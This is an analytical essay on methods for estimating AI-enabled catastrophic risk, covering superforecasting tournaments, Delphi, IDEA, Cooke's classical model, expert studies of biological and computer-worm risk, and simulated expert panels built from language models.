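|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
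| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle of a question's life, training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork without training reduced it by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The 8% effect is small, but impressive for a lesson that took less than an hour and still helped months later. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, but Mellers and colleagues also found that training and teamwork help in their main analysis, which compares scores within each question.

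### Choosing the best forecasters

The bottom row of the table shows the superforecasters. At the end of the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of its 12 experimental conditions, about the top 2%, and put these 60 people into five elite teams. They then improved, whereas they should have drifted back towards the average if their first-year results had been only luck. In the middle two weeks, their error was about a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams. Much of the advantage came from better discrimination, although they were also better calibrated.

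Skill also persisted among ordinary participants. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 people and more than 150,000 forecasts, found individual performance surprisingly consistent over time. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next, and that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. That is more than the correlation alone would predict, since only about 27% of the top 2% would remain in the top 2% a year later if skill were normally distributed.

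The elite teams may well explain part of the difference. The project had randomly assigned people to training and to ordinary teams, but it picked the superforecasters for their scores, then gave them talented colleagues and a flattering title. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the superforecasters would have done without the label, or how ordinary forecasters would have done with it. The result is strong evidence that a good record predicts later accuracy, but weaker evidence of inborn talent. The tournament tested superforecasters working in elite teams, so it did not test what someone gets by hiring just one.

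The volunteers were also more educated than the general public. They needed a bachelor's degree to enter, and 64% had some postgraduate training. The better forecasters among them scored higher on measures of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. In effect, the project compared educated people with one another and found that their records were a better guide to their forecasting ability than their credentials.

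### Combining the forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and working with others (in teams or prediction markets) with an advantage of roughly 10% each. They credit the statistical method of combining forecasts with a further 35% over a plain average, the project's largest single gain. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, explain the method. It gives more weight to recent forecasts and to people who have been accurate or have put in more effort. It then takes a geometric mean of the odds and raises the result to a power a, estimated from past questions:

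combined odds = (geometric mean of individual odds)ᵃ

Suppose three forecasters give 70%, 75% and 80%. Their odds are 2.33, 3 and 4, with a geometric mean of about 3.04, or 75%. If a is 2, this mean is squared to give combined odds of 9.2, and the probability rises to 90%. The reason for the adjustment is that each person holds only part of the evidence, so if three people have separate reasons to lean towards yes, the case for yes is stronger than any one of them realises. The adjustment makes the group overconfident if they have all read the same article.

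Researchers still disagree about this adjustment. AI Impacts quotes an unnamed expert who thinks its success in the tournament was a fluke, and notes that one superforecaster beat the algorithm in the second year. The adjustment could also seriously distort estimates of rare risks. With the same illustrative exponent of 2, three forecasters who all say 3% would produce a combined forecast of about 0.1%. An exponent that works well on elections and oil prices could therefore shrink the estimated risk of a catastrophe by a factor of thirty, with few outcomes to reveal the mistake.

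### How far ahead superforecasters can see

A forecast is more useful if it is accurate early. The project tested how many days in advance superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and compared them with regular forecasters predicting fewer days ahead. The best-known report of this work is *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015).

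Later accounts give different numbers. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that superforecasters did as well at 300 days as regular forecasters at 60, and attributed this to the 2015 paper. AI Impacts cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* for 300 days against 100, and also quotes a talk in which he said about 400 against 80. In all of these versions, superforecasters did as well as regular forecasters from three to five times as far ahead. The table above also shows a lead, since superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last.

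Good Judgment later looked for the same advantage outside the tournament. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 superforecasters with more than 14,000 members of the public on 108 questions over six years, matching forecasts made on the same question on the same day. The superforecasters' average error was 36% lower. Even 300 days before a question resolved, their average error was lower than the public's at 30 days. When Karvetski combined the forecasts within each group, the gap narrowed to 25%, because averaging helps a weaker crowd more.

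This was the company's own analysis of the people whose forecasts it sells, and the comparison group was weak. The typical member of the public had answered fewer than three of the questions, while the typical superforecaster had answered 25. One finding still matters a great deal to risk assessors, who work with small probabilities. When members of the public gave an outcome a probability near zero, averaging 0.4%, it happened 6.5% of the time, about sixteen times as often as they had forecast. Karvetski found no such pattern among the superforecasters.

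### Does better analysis give better probabilities?

A probability without reasons is hard for an official to act on. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, concedes in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the Good Judgment tournaments didn't examine the quality of explanations. Intelligence agencies have long tried to improve analysts' reasoning through structured techniques, in which analysts lay out their hypotheses and evidence in set steps. The evidence that these techniques also improve analysts' probabilities is mixed at best.

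Tetlock tested one such technique by asking some of his experts to break a question into detailed scenarios and judge the probability of each. For the possible break-up of Canada, the scenarios combined election results, a referendum, the state of the economy and the level of bad feeling. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes, because each vivid story seemed plausible on its own. After the experts had adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. In ACE, scenario training, which included a warning against this error, did improve accuracy in the first year, though less than probability training did.

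The best-known structured technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested it on working analysts with a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. One group had just been trained in the technique and used it, while the other had no such training and worked however they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. Afterwards, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1 and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%.

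IARPA followed ACE with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which paired people with machines, and with CREATE, a programme on reasoning in groups. In one CREATE project, SWARM at the University of Melbourne, members used a shared online platform to draft their own analyses, comment on and rate one another's, and put forward the best. Judges scored the quality of reasoning in the resulting written report.

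That kind of score is hard to produce reliably. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues, who worked on SWARM, had 15 people rate 64 reports against the US intelligence community's official standards for analysis. Individual raters agreed poorly even after training, but averaged ratings were reliable, and the team recommended at least three raters per report. The reports dealt with invented problems, which have no future outcome, so the study couldn't test whether the reports rated as better reasoned also gave better probabilities.

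In the experiment on competing hypotheses, trained analysts handled the evidence better but their forecasts were no more accurate, which gives some reason to doubt that careful reasoning makes forecasts accurate. One experiment on an artificial problem is weak evidence for a general rule. But an outside reviewer who finds a developer's risk report carefully argued has judged the quality of its reasoning, as the CREATE raters did, and shouldn't assume from this that its probabilities are accurate.

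### Was the contest with intelligence analysts fair?

Karvetski repeats the most famous claim about superforecasters, that they were over 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. AI Impacts gives the lead as 25–30% and explains that the comparison was with a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where analysts traded on the answers, rather than with individual analysts.

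The comparison was therefore between two whole systems, with the output of an algorithm that the project had tuned for accuracy set against a market price. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts*, point out that the project also ran prediction markets, which did about as well as the analysts' market. Much of the 30% thus seems to come from how the project combined its forecasts.

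The objection refutes the popular version of the claim but not a more modest one. When both groups used prediction markets, volunteers with public sources roughly matched professionals with access to secrets, which is still remarkable. The contest also provides little evidence about analysts' ordinary reports, which mostly give verbal ratings instead of probabilities.

### Short questions about familiar kinds of event

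A second objection, harder to answer, is that nobody has a past frequency to start from when forecasting a catastrophe caused by AI. The ACE questions ran for months and mostly concerned things that happen fairly often, such as leaders losing office. Mellers and colleagues described them in 2019 as unique events, and their details were unique. But when forecasting whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011, the best forecasters could start at about 20%, because that was how often such clashes happened in a four-month period.

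The same question shows why one surprise is weak evidence of skill. The best forecasters sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed without incident. Then on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone. ACE had about two hundred questions in its first two years, over which accidents like this could average out.

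Accuracy carried over between topics. The project sorted its questions by region, format and duration, and people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. Superforecasters also made finer distinctions than verbal scales allow, since rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% made the forecasts measurably less accurate. These findings support trusting their numbers on new questions of roughly the same sort, but don't establish that they can tell a risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5% or forecast accurately decades ahead.

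Tetlock is cautious about long-range forecasts. In his study of experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and he sees no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the very obvious. He has suggested breaking a large, distant question into smaller ones that bear on it and resolve sooner.

Karger argues that it is still worth asking about distant risks because policymakers already rely on unstated guesses about them, and published numbers at least give people something definite to disagree with. His institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and experts about risks up to 2100. He doesn't claim that their record shows who is right. "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," he says.

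## The case for structured expert judgement

Supporters of expert panels argue that, with so few past cases to draw on, estimates of AI risk depend on technical details that a generalist may not know to ask about.

Computer worms, malicious programs that spread between machines on their own, are a good example. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, count two attacks since 2009 in which a worm damaged data and cost at least $1 billion. That gives a yearly chance of about 13%, but a forecaster can't work out from it how much AI should change the figure. Halstead and Righetti conclude that one step, writing an "elite exploit", holds most attackers back. They use the term for code that takes over widely used software without any action by the victim. Both attacks came in 2017, within about two months of a leak of such exploits from the US National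 Security Agency. If Halstead and Righetti are right, an AI system could improve at most kinds of hacking and barely affect this risk until it could also write elite exploits.

Understanding the mechanism behind a risk doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities, as Tetlock's overconfident experts showed. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, which reports a study for the World Health Organization, warns that some experts may be too sure of their judgement and others may overestimate the chance of bad outcomes. Supporters of structured expert judgement therefore rely on expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities, to reduce or at least measure these biases.

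### Delphi and IDEA

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. Each expert privately gives an estimate and her reasons. A coordinator circulates these without names, and the experts revise their estimates, often over several rounds. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher's argument carries as much weight as a professor's, and people can change their minds without losing face. SaferAI, a non-profit that builds models of AI risk, used a Delphi study to get human estimates for its cyber risk models.

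Suppose three experts in a Delphi study give 1%, 2% and 20% for some risk. The third explains that a safeguard the others rely on has failed before, and in the next round the estimates are 6%, 8% and 15%. We can't tell from the estimates whether the first two learned something or just disliked being far from a colleague. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, criticises Delphi for removing uncertainty by forcing agreement. That criticism is too harsh on versions that keep the final estimates separate, but a narrow range at the end of a Delphi study is still weak evidence that the experts know the answer.

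The IDEA protocol lets experts talk to one another without asking them to agree. Its name stands for the four steps:

- **Investigate:** each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate.
- **Discuss:** the group sees everyone's estimates, and a facilitator helps them compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question.
- **Estimate:** each expert privately gives a second, final estimate.
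- **Aggregate:** the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, usually with a plain average.

To estimate a quantity under IDEA, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies in that range. Giving the extremes first makes her consider both high and low values before she settles on a best guess. Her stated confidence lets the analyst compare ranges from experts who mean different things by "plausible". Suppose an expert predicts between 100 and 400 cyberattacks next year, with a best guess of 200 and 60% confidence in the range. To compare this with another expert's 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which widens the range to between 50 and 500. This rescaling is only a rough convention, and it assumes that the expert's stated confidence is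 accurate.

### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts' confidence. In this method, called the classical model, the analyst mixes the questions of interest with seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn later. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the questions of interest.

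For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers: her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, and a 5% chance that it is above the last. The three numbers create four intervals, which should capture 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions. The calibration score measures how far her results depart from this pattern:

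calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains that the result is a p-value. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would score at least this badly by chance.

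An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores informativeness:

informativeness = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of all the plausible values that interval i covers. Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration multiplied by her informativeness.

In a hypothetical example, three experts answer ten seed questions whose answers could lie anywhere between 0 and 100. To simplify the arithmetic, each expert gives ranges of the same width for every question.

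| Expert | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 89% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 1% |
| C | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 10% |

B's ranges are five times as informative as A's, but six of the ten answers fell outside them, and his calibration score is over 400 times worse. In practice, the analyst would probably set a minimum calibration score that excludes him. C is well calibrated, but her ranges are too wide to be very useful. A therefore provides nearly all of the panel's answer on the questions of interest, even if B is the most famous of the three.

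### Does weighting work on new questions?

The classical model has long been used in practice. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, list uses in nuclear safety, forecasts of ice-sheet melting and the eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995. They also collected 49 studies since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, to test whether the weights help on questions that weren't used to set them.

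For each study, they calculated weights from about 80% of the seed questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest. They did this for every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten seed questions, and averaged the results. The weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the weighted panel would win at least 42 times in about two of every ten million tries.

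This test again scored forecasts by calibration times informativeness, which is the model's own standard. On calibration alone, the weighted panels did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. They scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. A regulator who mainly fears that the true value will fall outside the range could reasonably prefer equal weights.

The equally weighted panels' score of 0.54 may be the study's best evidence for expert panels. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5 on this score, so the panels were close to perfectly calibrated, as far as such small test sets can show. Yet about three quarters of the individual experts were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* had similarly found that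 fewer than a third of experts passed. Combining the ranges of a dozen experts can therefore work well, although relying on one expert's range is a bad idea.

How the analyst combines the experts' estimates also matters. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining their full probability distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were quite close to 200.

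Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions. Weighting by performance reduced the error by only about another 12%, and these comparisons probably overstate the benefit of weighting because they used the same questions that had set the weights.

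Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are really better than others or just luckier. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If the differences between experts were noise, the real panel's average calibration should be above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. Cooke has an interest in the method he invented, but this result is hard to explain away, and it agrees with the Good Judgment Project's evidence that forecasting skill persists.

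### A tournament inside an elicitation

The seed questions serve as a small forecasting tournament, and the scores determine whose probabilities count. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal seed question has an answer that nobody knows when the experts respond but that will become known afterwards. Tournament questions have the same property. Cooke and Tetlock therefore disagree less than they may seem to. Both would give weight to people with a good record, but Cooke first chooses candidates by their credentials and then tests them on their own subject.

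This tournament is short, with an average of about 12 seed questions per study. Each question reveals more than a yes/no question would, because the expert gives a range, but luck still matters a great deal. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. The tests support weighting as a general policy, but they are weak evidence that the weights in a particular panel favour the right person.

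Seed questions are also hard to write. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and Cooke and colleagues say the ice-sheet team spent more time agreeing on the seed questions than producing them. For AI risk, an analyst could ask about next year's software vulnerabilities or the result of a laboratory trial. Nobody yet knows how well accuracy on such questions predicts accuracy on questions about catastrophes.

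### The 2025 study of biological risk

The largest attempt to apply expert judgement to biological risk from AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute and its co-authors recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Of the experts, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. According to Wish Pittsburgh, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

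The main question was how likely humans are to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked for forecasts under 13 scenarios about what language models could do by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert's estimate for that scenario was 1.5%. Several other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

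For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, an extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. The experts may not have thought the test-passing model would cause all of them. Someone who learns that AI has matched top virologists would also conclude that AI is advancing quickly in general, and may raise her estimate for that reason.

In another scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

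The experts' forecasts of AI progress were badly wrong. Most participants thought no model would match the top virology team until after 2030. By April 2025, only months later, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. The generalists made the same mistake, so this is no reason to prefer them, but it does complicate the choice of which estimate to use. Anyone who takes the conditional forecasts at face value should now use something closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%, because the condition has been met.

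### The study of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran a smaller study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, paid them an average of about $700 each, and gave them a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates to avoid influencing them. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded. In a second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters and four experts took part.

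The study compared a baseline in which AI stops improving with a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. By default, respondents assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

The authors estimated the risk in two ways. Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that these attackers could launch a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, then

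chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If the probability for every class were 5%, the chance of an attack would be about 23% a year. At $10 billion of damage, the expected cost would be $2.3 billion a year. The model estimated the extra cost of AI help at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, using the respondents' probabilities and the paper's own range for damage, and counting only the first major attack.

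The second way was to ask respondents for the totals directly. The table shows the median answers for 2026.

| Group | Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with AI help | Increase over baseline | Expected damage from all worms, baseline | Expected damage, with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 41% | 3.5 times | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3 times | $10 billion | $33 billion |

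Both groups thought that AI help would roughly triple the chance of a very costly worm, but the experts' probability with AI help was almost three times the superforecasters'. Past attacks imply baseline damage of about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti call their respondents' far higher totals implausible and give them less weight. Very unlikely disasters may explain much of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected total. No forecasting record is long enough to show whether the right probability is 0.1% or 0.01%, and the lower figure would cut that contribution by 90%.

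Respondents disagreed most about whether states would be willing to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. They also differed over who would do most of the damage. The median respondent in each group thought safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk compared with unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Knowing where they disagreed may be more useful than the dollar figures, since it shows which facts are worth investigating.

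Respondents probably underestimated the pace of AI progress again. The median expert expected AI to give this level of help in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2030. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, Halstead and Righetti called those dates conservative. They found it hard to rule out that a freely available Mythos-level model without safeguards would already meet their definition.

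### Small, self-selected and unscored panels

Critics can fairly complain that such panels are small. If one of eight experts changes their mind, the median can move, and on a panel of four it can move a long way. For this reason, Halstead and Righetti describe their results as order-of-magnitude guides. Larger panels would fix this if organisers could find enough qualified people willing to take part.

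Self-selection is harder to fix, because people who study AI-enabled attacks probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. The biological study recruited some of its experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, and the worm study used experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Comparing experts with generalists is a partial check. The two groups gave similar answers in the biological study, which is reassuring, but in the worm study the experts were much more worried than the generalists. They could have known more, or the recruitment could have been biased.

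The lack of scoring is the most serious weakness. Cooke and colleagues distinguish sharply between surveys and structured expert judgement, and by their standard both AI studies are surveys. Each reports a group's median without giving more weight to members who have proved accurate. Unlike Delphi and IDEA, the worm study also gave respondents no chance to discuss and revise their answers. Waiting for 2028 to score the epidemic forecasts won't help much, since one year without an epidemic would barely distinguish a forecast of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

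However, researchers can score experts on questions that resolve sooner. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a laboratory trial. In the trial, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks in molecular biology, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

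| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, and the biosecurity experts came in between. This is a bad result for domain expertise, since the question was about laboratory work. Virologists may have forgotten how hard that work is for a beginner. But this was one trial, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between groups was statistically significant. All three groups overestimated how much the models would help, whereas participants in the earlier study had expected a model to take longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. Experts can therefore overestimate or underestimate models, depending on whether the question is about what people can do with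 a model's answers or about the answers themselves.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. They began this work after o3 had matched the virologists, a result that earlier respondents had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The respondents and the exact definition of an outbreak were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that how experts say they would react to a new capability may not predict how they do react.

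Twelve questions in the survey had known answers by the end, so Parry and colleagues could rank respondents by their accuracy on them, much as Cooke's method does with seed questions. The top fifth were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Before they saw the trial's results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%. But the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so a regulator who relied only on the most accurate respondents would still have to choose from a roughly seventyfold range.

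## The case for AI systems as risk estimators

Expert panels are small because few people qualify and the work is long. In 2025 SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the risk from one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Nine agreed. Each had to give 50 estimates, one for each of the risk model's ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, which meant giving a range and reasons for every estimate, then going through them all again after a group discussion. SaferAI reports in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks for just one of its nine scenarios.

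Other industries accept this kind of expense. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants that took several hundred experts and several years. But a nuclear plant changes little in that time, while an AI developer may release several new models, each needing its own assessment.

Panels of experts simulated by a language model could remove this bottleneck. When Lorenz and Fritz put SaferAI's ransomware questions to a simulated panel using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the run cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. At that price, a developer could repeat the assessment for every release, or whenever somebody disputed an assumption. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) favour trying language models because few people understand both AI and a particular risk, and because there is evidence that the models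 can forecast ordinary events. Their condition is that somebody first checks the results against human experts.

### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

SaferAI applied its method to cyberattacks in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. There were too many combinations to model, so they dropped the unrealistic ones and those in which AI would make little difference. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they settled on nine, ranging from email fraud by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states.

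They describe each scenario with four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step in a chain works. Estimators therefore give the chance of each step, assuming the one before it worked, and the model multiplies these chances to get the attack's overall chance of success.

For the baseline without AI help, Murray and colleagues took the value of each factor from case studies and from reports by police, government agencies and security companies. An expert reviewed each scenario. The data are limited because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses.

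The model also needs a measurable indicator of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Estimators judge what each factor's value would be if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Anyone can then look up the implied risk of a new system from its benchmark results without reconvening the panel. The weakness is that the benchmarks have to stand in for abilities they don't measure, such as deceiving people, which matters a great deal for email fraud.

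A simulation then combines the estimates. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible damage, with a probability for each part of it. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the draws follows a simple formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

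If the number of attackers could be anywhere from 10 to 60 and is most likely 20, the average is 25. If the range narrows to between 10 and 30, the average falls to 20. The expected damage therefore falls by a fifth, even though the most likely number is still 20.

Something similar happened with SaferAI's simulated experts, whose ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In two of the nine scenarios, this helped produce the odd result that late-2025 AI systems reduced the risk. The ranges weren't the only cause, since the simulated experts also gave reasons why current AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down.

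### Nine experts and five personas

Human and simulated panels both estimated just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the simulated panel, Murray and colleagues wrote five personas, descriptions of cybersecurity experts with different skills, and gave each to a copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt told each copy to break the benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied, and give final numbers, in that order. The researchers used a single round because a second one didn't improve the estimates much in early tests.

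The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human panel's estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Such a large gap in the total can come from modest gaps in the factors. In this invented example, the simulated panel is never more than 40% below the human one:

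| Factor | Without AI | With AI, human panel | With AI, simulated panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $12.5 million | $200 million | $38.9 million |

The human panel's total is about five times the simulated panel's, and its estimate of the damage AI adds is about seven times as large ($187.5 million against $26.4 million). If the simulated panel were 70% lower than the human panel on all three quantities, its total would be 37 times smaller even if both panels gave the same chance of success.

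Small differences in probability also compound over a chain of steps. If the human panel gives each of an attack's six steps an 80% chance of success and the simulated panel gives each 75%, their estimates for the whole attack are 26% and 18%.

The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did. Their agreement may have been justified, but five prompts to the same model could easily produce less variety than nine people. As the assumed AI capability rose, the human panel gave more weight to extreme damage, while the simulated panel showed no clear pattern. This difference could matter a lot for catastrophic risk, where rare, extreme outcomes can make up most of the expected damage.

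The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower than it for attackers with AI help. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the experts left blank 13% of the spaces for explaining their answers, which is understandable given how many there were.

Nobody knows which panel's total is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated panel's total is too low. They say that language models also resembled the more conservative human experts in earlier experiments at SaferAI, which Quarks and others describe in a technical report on simulated expert judgement. But the human panel's total could be too high. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, all three groups of human forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices.

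Only simulated experts estimated the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios, so any bias in their estimates affects most of SaferAI's results. One cybersecurity expert checked all their figures for implausible values, but Murray and colleagues still advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Coherence, agreement and accuracy

The 6% figure shows only that the simulated experts agree with nine people, not that the simulated experts' probabilities are nearly right. Agreement with experts is different from accuracy, which means that estimates match the real world, and from coherence, which means that an estimator's numbers are consistent with each other.

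Suppose the true chance of a successful attack is 20% with help from a weak AI system and 40% with help from a strong one. A panel of human experts estimates 5% and 10%, and a simulated panel gives 6% and 11%. Both sets of estimates are coherent and agree closely, but they are far too low. A third panel gives 22% and 19%. Its estimates disagree with the experts' and are incoherent, because a stronger system shouldn't help attackers less, but both are closer to the true values.

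SaferAI's simulated panel had this sort of incoherence. Some of its estimates fell as the benchmark task got harder, even though the prompt said the AI system could also do all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that an easier task may have seemed more relevant to the step in question, or that the language model's judgement of difficulty may have been more accurate than their own ranking. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which would have made it easier to keep their answers consistent.

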